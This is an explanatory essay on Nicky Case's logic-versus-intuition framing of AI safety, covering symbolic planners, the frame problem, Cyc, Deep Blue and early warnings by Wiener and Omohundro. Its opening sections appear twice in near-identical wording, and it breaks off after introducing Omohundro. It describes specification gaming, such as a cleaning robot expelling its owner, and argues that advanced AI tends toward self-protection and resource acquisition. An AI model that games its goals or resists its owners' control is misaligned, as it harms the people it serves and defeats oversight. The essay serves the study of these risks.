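# Logic Without Intuition, Intuition Without Logic: Two AI Safety Risks and the Problem of Uniting the Two Abilities

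## The argument about logic and intuition in AI

AI researchers have built programs in two broad ways. In symbolic AI, the leading approach from the 1950s to the 1990s, a programmer writes rules, and the program applies them to symbols that a person can read, such as the pieces on a chessboard or the premises of a proof. A neural network learns its behaviour from data. It consists of many simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. A training procedure changes the weights a little after each batch of examples until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes the network's rules, and people can't read them from the trained network because a large network has billions of weights, almost none of which means anything on its own.

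People who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, worry about different failures in the two kinds of program. Nicky Case, who makes online explainers such as *The Evolution of Trust*, based an introduction to the field on that difference and published the first part in May 2024. In *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans*, habryka (2024) recommended it to readers of LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. habryka liked some of the contrast between "logic" and "intuition" but thought it less central to how AI will develop. Case warned that the introduction's history was heavily simplified.

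### Case's four claims

Case uses "logic" to mean step-by-step thinking. To add 27 and 48, a person adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, adds 2, 4 and 1 to get 7, and reads off 75. Each step follows from the earlier ones by a rule, so anyone who doubts the answer can check each step for a mistake. Case uses "intuition" to mean recognition that comes all at once, as when someone looks at a photograph and sees a cat. If asked for a rule for recognizing cats, that person might suggest "a round head with two pointed ears", but some owls also fit that description, and a cat seen from behind does not.

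With the two words in that sense, the argument runs as follows.

1. A system with logic but no intuition reaches its goals in ways nobody wanted. It plans well, but it lacks common sense and any grasp of what people care about beyond the wording of the goal.
2. Nobody can verify a system with intuition but no logic. It may have picked up prejudices from its data, or be slightly and dangerously wrong, or break down in a new situation, and it offers no steps for a person to check.
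3. Nobody yet knows how to unite the two abilities in one system.
4. Uniting them would bring the largest benefits and the largest risks of AI.

Case uses a comic to illustrate the trouble with pure logic. A household robot ordered to keep the house clean reasons that people cause the mess, and throws its owner out. The robot reasons correctly, but its specification (a precise statement of what a system must or must not do) leaves out nearly everything the owner cares about. Researchers call this specification gaming.

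In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called the reward after some of them, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The specification is then the reward instead of a sentence, and its designer can forget things just as easily as the robot's owner did. This somewhat weakens the argument, because most reinforcement learning today trains neural networks, which belong on the intuition side of Case's history.

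The claim about intuition concerns verification, which means proving that a system meets its specification for every input covered. Testing is weaker because it shows only that the system behaved correctly on the inputs somebody tried. A program that sorts lists has a short specification (the output holds the same items as the input, in ascending order), and a programmer can prove that the program meets it for every list. A cat recogniser is hard to verify for two reasons. The first, which Case gives, is that nobody can follow what happens between the picture and the answer. The second is that nobody can write the specification. A prover cannot use "Answer *cat* exactly when the picture shows a cat" unless somebody can define, in terms of pixels, which pictures show cats, and anyone who could do that would not have needed the network. The difficulty of writing down what people mean therefore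 underlies both safety worries, and giving the network some logic would remove only part of the worry about intuition.

Case expects so much from uniting logic and intuition because each kind of system has lacked one of the two, which kept it fairly harmless. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could out-plan any human opponent but could learn nothing outside chess. The language models of early 2024 could learn almost any subject from text but made mistakes in long chains of reasoning. A system with both abilities could plan against people in any field it learned. The hoped-for benefits also depend on combining the two, since scientific discovery seems to need both. Case cites the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote in 1908 that unconscious work plays an undeniable part in mathematical invention, and Einstein, who said that he thought in images and muscular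 sensations before he looked for words.

To explain why nobody had united logic and intuition in AI, Case offers little more than the comparison that people have jets and backpacks, yet jetpacks are still hard to build. The comparison is fair as a caution, but it does not identify an obstacle.

### One kind of thinking or two

Case takes the distinction between intuition and logic from psychology, where the two are called System 1 and System 2. Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed an early version in the 1970s, and Daniel Kahneman made it famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). System 1 is quick and effortless, and people use it to recognise a face or keep a bicycle upright. System 2 is slow and takes effort, as when someone plans a route through an unfamiliar town. Intuition and calculation lead to different answers in a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and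 the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people think of "ten cents" before they have calculated anything. If the ball costs *b*, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, so 2*b* + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs five cents.

Psychologists disagree about whether intuition and logic are two separate systems. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, objected that dual-process theorists group together contrasts that need not coincide: associative versus rule-based, unconscious versus conscious, effortless versus effortful, and error-prone versus rational. They held that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, and that the same rule can produce either. Gigerenzer's stock example is a fielder catching a high ball. The fielder watches the ball and adjusts his running speed to keep the angle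 of his gaze constant, which brings him to where the ball lands. Most players do this without being able to say so, but a coach could state the rule in one sentence and a beginner could follow it on purpose.

To them, the interesting question is how a person selects one rule over another. The task and the person's memory narrow the candidates, and the choice then depends on the person's spare mental capacity and on how well a rule seems to suit the situation. They also denied that deliberation is generally more accurate. A crude rule that ignores most of the information can beat an elaborate one when it fits the environment.

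In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich (2013) defended a narrower version of the distinction. They wrote of two types of processing instead of two systems, and they stopped treating the long lists of contrasts as definitions. They defined Type 2 processing as drawing on working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, and as letting a person reason about a supposition while keeping it separate from what they believe. Type 1 processing runs by itself without that store. Speed, consciousness and accuracy often go along with one type or the other but don't define it. Their evidence includes experiments in which time pressure, or a list of items to remember, pushes people towards the intuitive answer, and the finding that people with higher measured intelligence more often override an intuitive answer that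 is wrong.

The narrower version seems to me better supported, and the point about rules does little to weaken it, because any computation can be described as following rules. But neither side gives much support to a history of AI with logic in one era and intuition in another. If a fielder can unconsciously follow the same rule that a beginner follows consciously, then whether a process follows rules is a separate question from whether anyone can see them. Case came close to this point in a side note suggesting that step-by-step reasoning may itself be a series of small intuitive reflexes.

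## The argument about logic and intuition in AI

Researchers have built AI programs in two broad ways. In symbolic AI, the leading approach from the 1950s to the 1990s, a programmer writes rules, and the program applies them to symbols that a person can read, such as those for the pieces on a chessboard or the premises of a proof. A neural network gets its behaviour from data instead. It consists of many simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections, whose adjustable strengths are called weights. A training procedure changes the weights a little after each batch of examples until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes the network's rules or can read them off the weights afterwards, because a large network has billions of weights and hardly any of them mean anything on their own.

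People who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, worry about different failures in the two kinds of program. Nicky Case, who makes online explainers such as *The Evolution of Trust*, built an introduction to the field around that difference and published its first part in May 2024. In *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans*, habryka (2024) recommended it to readers of LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk happens. habryka liked some of the contrast between "logic" and "intuition" but thought it less central to how AI will develop. Case also warned that the introduction heavily simplified the history.

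### Case's four claims

Case uses "logic" to mean step-by-step thinking. To add 27 and 48, for example, a person adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds 2, 4 and 1 to get 7, which gives 75. Each step follows from earlier ones by a rule, so anyone who doubts the answer can check the steps for a mistake. Intuition, for Case, is recognition that comes all at once, as when someone looks at a photograph and sees a cat. If pressed for a rule, they might say "a round head with two pointed ears", but that description also fits some owls and doesn't fit a cat with its back turned.

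With the two words in that sense, the argument runs as follows.

1. A system with logic but no intuition reaches its goals in ways nobody wanted. It plans well, but it lacks common sense and any grasp of what people care about beyond the wording of the goal.
2. Nobody can verify a system with intuition but no logic. It may have picked up prejudices from its data, or be slightly and dangerously wrong, or break down in a new situation, and it offers no steps for a person to check.
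3. Nobody yet knows how to unite the two abilities in one system.
4. Uniting them would bring the largest benefits and the largest risks of AI.

Case uses a comic to illustrate the trouble with pure logic. A household robot ordered to keep the house clean reasons that people cause the mess and throws its owner out. The robot's reasoning contains no error, but its specification (a precise statement of what a system must or must not do) left out nearly everything the owner cared about. Researchers call this kind of outcome "specification gaming."

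A specification can be a reward instead of a sentence. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called the reward after some of them, and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The designer of the reward can forget things just as easily as the robot's owner did. This somewhat weakens the argument, because most reinforcement learning today trains neural networks, which belong on the intuition side of Case's history.

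Verification means proving that a system meets its specification for every input covered. Testing is weaker because it shows only that the system behaved correctly on the inputs somebody tried. For a program that sorts lists, the specification is short (the output holds the same items as the input, in ascending order), and a programmer can prove that the program meets it for every list. Nobody can do the same for a cat recogniser, for two reasons. The first, which Case gives, is that nobody can follow what happens between the picture and the answer. The second is that nobody can write the specification. "Answer *cat* exactly when the picture shows a cat" can't be used in a proof unless somebody defines, in terms of pixels, which pictures show cats, and anyone who could do that would not have needed the network. The difficulty of writing down what people mean therefore underlies both safety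 worries, and adding some logic to a network would not remove it.

Case expects so much from uniting logic and intuition because each kind of system has had a gap that kept it fairly harmless. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could out-plan its opponent but could learn nothing outside chess. The language models of early 2024 could learn almost any subject from text but struggled with long chains of reasoning. A system with neither gap could out-plan people in almost any field. The hoped-for benefits also come from combining the two abilities, since scientific discovery seems to need both. Case cites the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote in 1908 that unconscious work plays an undeniable part in mathematical invention, and Einstein, who described his own thinking as visual and muscular, with words playing no role.

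Case's explanation for why nobody had managed to unite logic and intuition is little more than a comparison with jetpacks, which are still hard to come by even though people have both jets and backpacks. The comparison is a fair caution, but it does not identify an obstacle.

### One kind of thinking or two

Case takes the pair from psychology, where they are called System 1 and System 2. Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed an early version of the distinction in the 1970s, and Daniel Kahneman made it famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). People use System 1, which is quick and effortless, to recognise a face or keep a bicycle upright. They use System 2, which is slow and takes effort, to plan a route through an unfamiliar town. A well-known puzzle shows how the two can conflict. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball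 cost? Most people think of "ten cents" before they have calculated anything. If the ball costs *b*, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, so 2*b* + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs five cents.

Psychologists disagree about whether intuition and deliberation are two separate systems. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, objected that dual-process theorists group together contrasts that need not coincide: associative against rule-based, unconscious against conscious, effortless against effortful, error-prone against rational. They held that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, and that the same rule can produce either. Gigerenzer often uses the example of a fielder catching a high ball. The fielder watches the ball and adjusts his running speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant, which brings him to where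 it lands. Most players follow this rule without being able to state it, but a coach could explain it in one sentence and a beginner could follow it deliberately.

On their view, the open question is how a person selects one rule over another. The task and the person's memory narrow the candidates, and the choice then depends on how much mental capacity the person has to spare and how well a rule seems to suit the situation. They also denied that deliberation is generally more accurate than intuition. A crude rule that ignores most of the information can beat an elaborate one when it fits the environment.

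In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich (2013) defended a narrower version of the distinction. They wrote of two types of processing instead of two systems, and they declined to treat the long lists of contrasts between them as definitions. They defined Type 2 processing by two features. It draws on working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, and it lets a person reason about a supposition while keeping it separate from what they believe. Type 1 processing runs by itself without that store. Speed, consciousness and accuracy often correlate with one type or the other but don't define it. Their evidence includes experiments in which people give the intuitive answer more often when they are under time pressure or have to remember a list of items.

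This narrower version holds up fairly well, and the point about rules does little to weaken it, because any computation can be described as following rules. But neither side gives much support for dividing the history of AI into an era of logic followed by an era of intuition. If a fielder can follow a rule without being aware of it and a beginner can follow the same rule explicitly, then whether a process follows rules is a separate question from whether anyone can see them. Case came close to this point in a side note on whether step-by-step reasoning might itself be a series of small intuitive reflexes.

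### Bengio's plan for System 2 deep learning

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his part in developing deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), also discussed logic and intuition in his December 2019 talk at the NeurIPS conference, "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning". Case relies on this talk for the view that existing methods would stop producing progress unless the field changed its approach. Bengio argued that networks did well at what people do by intuition, but needed far more examples than people need and did badly when a new situation combined familiar pieces in an unfamiliar way.

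All his remedies still relied mainly on learning. He wanted to build on attention, which lets a network learn which parts of its input to weigh most heavily at a given moment, and use it to pick out a handful of high-level concepts at a time, as conscious thought appears to do. This approach assumes that useful knowledge can be expressed with only a few concepts. For example, "If I drop the ball, it will fall" involves very few and is still nearly always right. He also wanted networks made of modules that each learn one mechanism, so that a change in the world would require changing only one or two of them.

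A small example shows why Bengio tied this to cause and effect. A learner with data on altitude, A, and temperature, B, can represent their joint probability as P(A) × P(B | A) or as P(B) × P(A | B), and both forms fit the original data equally well. If new data come from a flatter country, the mix of altitudes changes, but the way altitude affects temperature does not. A learner using the first form then has to relearn only P(A), which has 9 free parameters if each variable can take ten values, while a learner using the second has to relearn both parts, which have 99 in total. Fast adaptation after a change is therefore a clue to which variable causes the other, and Bengio proposed using it to train networks.

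He advised against a return to hand-written rules. He wanted some of what symbolic AI could do, such as applying a known rule to new objects, but thought it could not learn on a large scale, connect its symbols to the perceived world, or handle uncertainty well. This put him at odds with advocates of neurosymbolic AI, such as the psychologist Gary Marcus, who want to join neural networks to explicit symbolic reasoning. The talk set out a research programme with some small demonstrations. It is good evidence that a leading researcher thought the problem of uniting the two abilities was unsolved in 2019, but weaker evidence that solving it required the particular mechanisms he had in mind.

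### The objection from legibility

The most searching criticism of Case's argument came in a long and mostly friendly comment under habryka's post. The commenter preferred to describe the gap as "explicit vs implicit or legible and illegible reasoning". Reasoning is legible when a person can follow how it led to the result. Legibility therefore depends on both the reasoning and the reader, whereas logic and intuition, in Case's sense, are abilities.

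Game-playing programs show the difference between logic and intuition. *Limits to Legibility* uses the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. One part of it searches through possible moves and replies, and anyone who knows Go can read the result as a sequence of board positions. The other part is a neural network whose output amounts to an intuition about how promising a position is, learned from a huge number of games. The commenter made a similar point about Stockfish, a leading chess program, which still relies on explicit search but uses a small neural network to score positions. In both programs, intuition works alongside logic rather than replacing it. The commenter also dates the turning point to 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, rather than to 2000, as Case does.

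The more serious complaint is that the frame conflates two largely unrelated distinctions. One is between two kinds of safety problem: badly chosen goals and the strategic behaviour that follows from them, and learned systems that are opaque or brittle, or have picked up the wrong goal. The other is between the AI of twenty or thirty years ago and the AI of today. A reader who merges these distinctions may conclude that literal-minded pursuit of a goal was a problem only in symbolic programs and disappeared with them. Nothing in the argument supports that conclusion, and reinforcement learning is a plain reason to expect the opposite.

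The commenter also doubted that deep learning needs logic put in by hand, because people had predicted this for as long as deep learning had existed and it had basically never come true. When developers got networks to reason more explicitly, they used more training, put more code and written-out reasoning in the data, or taught the network to call on an outside tool. Reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI released in September 2024, have since supported the commenter's view. They are language models that learn through reinforcement learning to work through a long series of written steps, and nobody programs the rules of inference into them.

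If the objection is right, and it mostly seems to be, some of Case's claims hold up better than others. The warning about unwanted solutions still holds if it doesn't depend on AI lacking common sense. A system can understand very well what people want and still pursue whatever its specification or training rewarded, so better intuition doesn't guarantee that it will avoid unwanted solutions. The warning about verification also holds, but as a warning about illegible reasoning of any kind. A network might carry out ten steps of sound inference inside its weights and still be no easier for a human to check than a cat recogniser. Even written steps help only if they actually produced the answer.

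The claim that nobody can unite the two abilities is weakened most, because it combines the question of whether a single system can both recognise and reason with the question of whether people can follow its reasoning. The commenter noticed that academic researchers often confuse these questions too. They want the power of learned systems with enough transparency for proof, and some come to assume that a system without readable thoughts cannot be competent. A developer could unite the two abilities through training alone without making the system's reasoning any easier to follow. Case's forecast of the greatest benefits and risks depends only on what a system can do, so it would apply fully to such a system, which could plan as the old programs did but would lack the readable steps that made them easy to check.

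## Planning programs without common sense (1956 to 2000)

The programs on the logic side of Case's history had readable steps because people had written down everything the programs worked with. In 1955 and 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Other researchers hoped programs could choose actions in the same way. Given a description of a room and a rule for what each action does there, a program could work out what to do much as it would find a proof.

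### How a symbolic planner works

STRIPS, a planner for a robot that moved objects around at the Stanford Research Institute, became the standard model. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described its design in *STRIPS* before the program was finished. A state of the world is a list of facts in logical notation, such as AT(B, b) for "object B is at place b". Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the robot can perform it, a delete list of the facts it makes false, and an add list of the facts it makes true. To work out the result of an action, the planner removes the facts on the delete list from the current state and adds those on the add list. It then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one in which the goal holds.

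Suppose a household robot has to clear a table. Its planner has a list of five facts: the robot is at the table, its hand is empty, the table is upright, the book is on the table, and the newspaper is on the table. The goal is an empty hand and a clear table. The planner counts the table as clear when the list has no fact of the form "X is on the table." The robot has three kinds of action.

| Action | Precondition | Deletes | Adds |
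|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up *x* | robot at table, hand empty, *x* on table | hand empty, *x* on table | robot holds *x* |
| Shelve *x* | robot holds *x* | robot holds *x* | *x* on shelf, hand empty |
| Tip the table | robot at table, hand empty, table upright | table upright, every fact "*x* on table" | "*x* on floor" for each of those things |

A simple search tries every plan of one action, then every plan of two, and so on. Three actions are possible at the start. Picking up either the book or the newspaper leaves the other on the table. Tipping the table clears it and keeps the hand empty, so the search stops there. It never reaches the plan a person would want, which takes four actions (pick up the book, shelve it, pick up the newspaper, shelve it). The real table also holds a vase, but the planner has no fact about it and so can't predict that tipping the table will smash it.

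Adding the fact "the vase is on the table" would not save the vase. Tipping the table would now put the vase on the floor with the other things, and the goal would still be met. Somebody also has to enter that vases are fragile, that fragile things break when they fall off tables, and that the owner minds. What the owner minds is part of the goal, and goals taken literally are dangerous even when the description of the room is good.

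STRIPS searched less blindly than this. It compared the current facts with the goal and looked for actions whose add lists would reduce the difference, a strategy taken from Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver. But a better search can't make up for a missing fact, as an example that Nilsson and Fikes worked through shows. The robot starts at place a, object B is at b and object C is at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. The planner's solution is to go to c, push C to b, and then push B from b to k. B is still at b when C arrives. The description includes a formula that rules out one object being in two places, but none that rules out two objects being in one place. This is harmless if b is a large area, but if b has room for only one object, the robot pushes C into B, even though the plan is still valid according to the description.

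### The frame and qualification problems

The obvious remedy is to write down more facts. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, proposed a program that would do everyday reasoning from a list of written premises. In *Programs with Common Sense*, written in the late 1950s, he pointed out that programmers were already tackling problems that require high intelligence in people, while no program could do some verbal reasoning that almost anybody finds trivial. His attempts to write such reasoning in logic ran into two difficulties.

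The first is the frame problem, which McCarthy (1987), in *The Frame Problem Today*, defined as the problem of how to avoid stating everything that an action does *not* change. He and Patrick Hayes had posed it in 1969. In one of their examples, they wanted to prove that if one person looks up another's number and dials it, the two will be in conversation. The proof failed because the premises did not establish that the caller still has a telephone after opening the phone book, or that the other person is still at home. They could add the missing premises by hand, but with *n* actions and *m* changeable facts, a programmer might need *m* × *n* of them. Fifty actions and two thousand facts could require 100,000 statements, nearly all of them trivial, such as "moving a block does not change its colour".

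Nilsson and Fikes avoided this problem with a convention that the planner treats anything an action's lists don't mention as unchanged. An earlier planner by Cordell Green needed an explicit axiom that objects stay put when the robot moves, and might have to prove again after every move that a box was where it had been. The convention removed that work, and it is a good solution for simple actions. But if the programmer forgets to list an effect, the planner's next state will contain a false fact. For example, if the programmer lists the vase but forgets to include it among the things that tipping the table moves, the next state has a vase standing on an overturned table.

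The second difficulty is the qualification problem, which concerns what must be true *before* an action can work. I find it the more serious of the two for safety. McCarthy's 1980 paper *Circumscription* uses the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Anybody can think of another requirement, however long the list grows.

McCarthy made the point with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A program can represent each state by three numbers, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and can be solved in eleven crossings, ending at 000. McCarthy then imagined a solver who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. If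 the puzzle-setter excludes bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter, and when told the boat solution, he objects that the boat might leak. Nothing in the puzzle's original wording, even when translated into logic, rules out the bridge, the helicopter or the leak.

McCarthy's answer was a rule for jumping to conclusions, which he called circumscription. It lets a program conjecture that the only things with a certain property are the ones that the known facts force to have it. Let *A*(*P*) be the known facts about a property *P*, and let Φ be any other property that could take its place. The rule is

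*A*(Φ) ∧ ∀*x* (Φ(*x*) → *P*(*x*)) → ∀*x* (*P*(*x*) → Φ(*x*)).

In words, if Φ fits all the facts about *P*, and everything with Φ has *P*, the program concludes that everything with *P* has Φ. For example, if the facts are "A is a block, B is a block and C is a block", and Φ means "is A, B or C", both conditions hold and the program concludes that there are no other blocks. If it later receives the fact that D is a block, Φ no longer fits and the program withdraws the conclusion. In ordinary logic, by contrast, adding premises never invalidates a proof. *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1984) extended the method to the frame problem by having the program assume that as little as possible about a situation is abnormal.

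Circumscription rules out the bridge and the helicopter, but it also wrongly rules out the vase. If *P* means "is on the table", and the book and the newspaper are the only known cases, the program concludes that nothing else is on the table. McCarthy acknowledged that such a conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. That is a fair assumption in a puzzle, because the setter promises it. On a real riverbank, he thought it should count as a hypothesis, and a cautious program might look for more facts before acting. But the program would need some idea of where to look, which again requires common sense.

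### Entering knowledge by hand

From the 1970s, many researchers built expert systems, which were programs for narrow subjects in which a few hundred rules might be enough. MYCIN, from Stanford, used about 450 rules to advise doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. If a rule's pattern matched what the doctor had typed in about the patient, the program carried out the rule's action, which might add a conclusion or prompt another question. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reported that MYCIN scored better than practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease when they worked under the same conditions. It could also explain its reasoning, so that the doctor could decide whether to accept the advice.

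MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but had no terms for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera kills through fluid loss, and the patient would most likely have died long before the course ended. This is the same failure as in the vase example, in a program that had outperformed physicians in its own field. McCarthy thought a doctor would notice and treat the diarrhoea, so MYCIN was usable as long as its user supplied the common sense. It never went into routine use, and the experts McCarthy asked gave different reasons why.

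More rules of the same kind would not have helped much. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the same lecture, McCarthy observed that colliding objects often make a noise, and that a person can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or work out that a dog will hear an intruder on the gravel. A rule like MYCIN's ties a fact to one use. MYCIN had rules for choosing a treatment but none for predicting its effects, so users could not ask it what might go wrong with penicillin.

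In 1984 Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began Cyc, a project to give programs common sense by writing down what everybody knows. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gave examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, though half a table isn't a table. Such facts seldom appear in print because writers assume readers know them. He thought that programs could not learn them from text either, since understanding text already requires them. For example, a reader needs to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". He therefore planned to enter about a million facts by hand so that, beginning in the mid-1990s, the system could collect more by reading and learning.

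By 1995 the team had spent a hundred person-years and entered about a million axioms. Prototypes could link databases with different layouts and pick out absurd records, such as an employee hired before birth. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the company marketing Cyc was applying it to finance and to choosing patients, with reasons given for each choice. Cyc had flagged one possible case of insider dealing by inferring from an old organisational chart that two people once sat next to each other and so knew each other. These are real uses and the inference is a good one, though the account comes from the company. The article also described staff interviewing experts and entering what they said, more than twenty years after Cyc was meant to start reading for itself.

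Yuxi Liu's critical essay *Cyc* puts the project's total after forty years at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Secrecy at Lenat's company, Cycorp, makes that verdict hard to check from outside, but the figures are suggestive. A million axioms in a hundred person-years is 10,000 per person per year, and 30 million in 2,000 is 15,000. If the system had begun to learn on a large scale, the rate should have risen far more. Lenat warned against reading much into such counts, because one general rule can replace a million particular ones, so I treat this only as supporting evidence. Cyc did show that a large team can write down a great deal of common sense and get useful inferences from it, but it did not produce the takeoff that Lenat had planned for.

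Even a perfect Cyc would not have saved the vase by itself. It could have supplied the rule that vases break, but a person or a camera would still have had to supply the fact that this particular table had a vase on it.

### Deep Blue and Moravec's paradox

Chess programs don't face this problem, because the position of the pieces, whose turn it is and a few facts about earlier moves describe the game completely, and no unlisted object can affect it. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, relied on this. It searched through its own possible moves, the replies to each, the answers to those, and so on, until it reached positions where it had to stop. It scored those positions and worked backwards, assuming each side would pick its best move.

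Suppose Deep Blue is comparing two moves, and a higher score is better for it. The opponent can answer the first move in ways that lead to scores of 0 and 2, so that move is worth 0, the worse of the two. One reply to the second move leads to −3. The program can drop the second move without looking at any other reply, because the opponent can already hold that move's score to −3 or lower. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the choice of move, and it saves an enormous amount of computation.

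Deep Blue ran on hundreds of purpose-built chips and could examine up to 200 million positions a second. It followed forcing lines, such as a series of checks, further than quiet ones. It scored positions using roughly 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king, which engineers had chosen and largely weighted by hand with advice from grandmasters. This human-written formula was the program's substitute for a chess player's judgement.

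Deep Blue could not see the board or move a piece, so a member of the IBM team sat opposite Kasparov, typed in his moves and played the computer's replies. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had written in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was hard or impossible to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Seeing and moving are the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection and feel effortless because they work below awareness, whereas abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and badly.

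The evolutionary story is plausible but hard to test. A simpler explanation accounts for many of the same facts. Programmers could only write rules they could state, and people can state the rules of things they were taught, such as arithmetic and chess. They can't state rules for recognising a vase or Case's cat. McCarthy's example of a spilled glass of water fits this explanation. Everybody in the room expects the glass to break and the water to splash less than ten feet, and nobody predicts this by solving the equations of fluid flow. If this explanation is right, the paradox is about hand-written programs and gives no reason to expect the same tasks to be hard for a machine that learned from examples.

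### What could be checked

A person or a second program can completely check a plan produced by a planner like STRIPS. The checker starts from the initial list of facts, confirms that the first action's precondition holds, applies the action's deletions and additions, and repeats this for each later action. If the goal holds at the end, the plan is valid. If the search has also tried every shorter sequence without reaching the goal, no shorter plan exists.

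The check establishes that the plan achieves the goal if the initial facts are true and each action has exactly the effects listed for it. It does not establish that either condition holds, or that the program's description of the world is complete. Nilsson and Fikes themselves separated applying an action to the list of facts, which happens during planning, from running the routine that moves the robot. In the table example, a checker would approve the tipping plan every time, correctly by the standard it applies, and somebody would have to compare the list with the room to find the mistake.

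Inspecting each step is also a weaker safeguard when there are very many steps. At full speed, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes. A chess player could make sense of any one of them, but nobody could read them all. When Kasparov suspected after the second game that a person had intervened, he asked for the machine's logs, because nobody could tell from the moves alone.

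Large rule bases had a similar difficulty. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argued that a system such as Cyc can show its full reasoning behind an answer and the source of every fact it used. This is an advantage, although they conceded that inference becomes much too slow if the logic can express everything English can, unless the designers find ways around the problem. But a trace of the reasoning explains only an answer the system has already given, so someone adding a rule can't use it to see which other answers will change.

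Cyc's builders had met this problem early on. At first they gave each assertion a number for how certain it was. Lenat recalled that people who build such systems end up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule narrowly overrides another, and that the scheme became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The team dropped most of the numbers, treated assertions as true by default, and had the program weigh arguments for and against a conclusion. This made each argument easier to read, but a new assertion could still change the program's answer to a question that the assertion's author had never considered.

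## Why a literal-minded planner was thought dangerous (1960 to 2020)

If a robot clears a table by tipping it over and breaks a vase, its owner can switch it off. The people who first warned about literal-minded machines were worried about larger damage that owners could not step in to stop. Case's first claim is that such damage comes from a lack of common sense. Several of the writers behind the warning thought it could happen even if the machine understood everything it needed to, but their critics thought this made no sense.

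### The purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener was the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the popular belief that a machine must always stay under its makers' control because nothing comes out of it except what they put in.

His counterexample was IBM's program for playing checkers, so the warning that people now attach to rule-based planners began with a program that learned. The checkers program weighted features of the game, as Deep Blue later did, but it could also stop playing from time to time, review the record of past games, and work out which weights fitted the won games better than the lost ones. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it was markedly better than the person who had programmed it.

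Wiener expected disaster when a machine's owner has described its purpose incompletely and the machine acts too fast for anyone to correct it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country it was meant to defend. He compared such machines to the magic in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. If people can't interfere once the machine has started, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

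An off switch did not reassure Wiener much, because a person also has to know when to use it. He pointed to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may work perfectly but who can't stand up because their limbs send back no information about their position. Similarly, an owner may have full power to stop a machine but learn too late that he should have. This danger arises because the machine acts quickly and has been given an incomplete purpose. Wiener did not explain why a machine with a harmless purpose might also act to keep its owner from stopping it.

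### Why most goals favour survival and resources

Nearly fifty years later, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered an explanation in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to try to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies.

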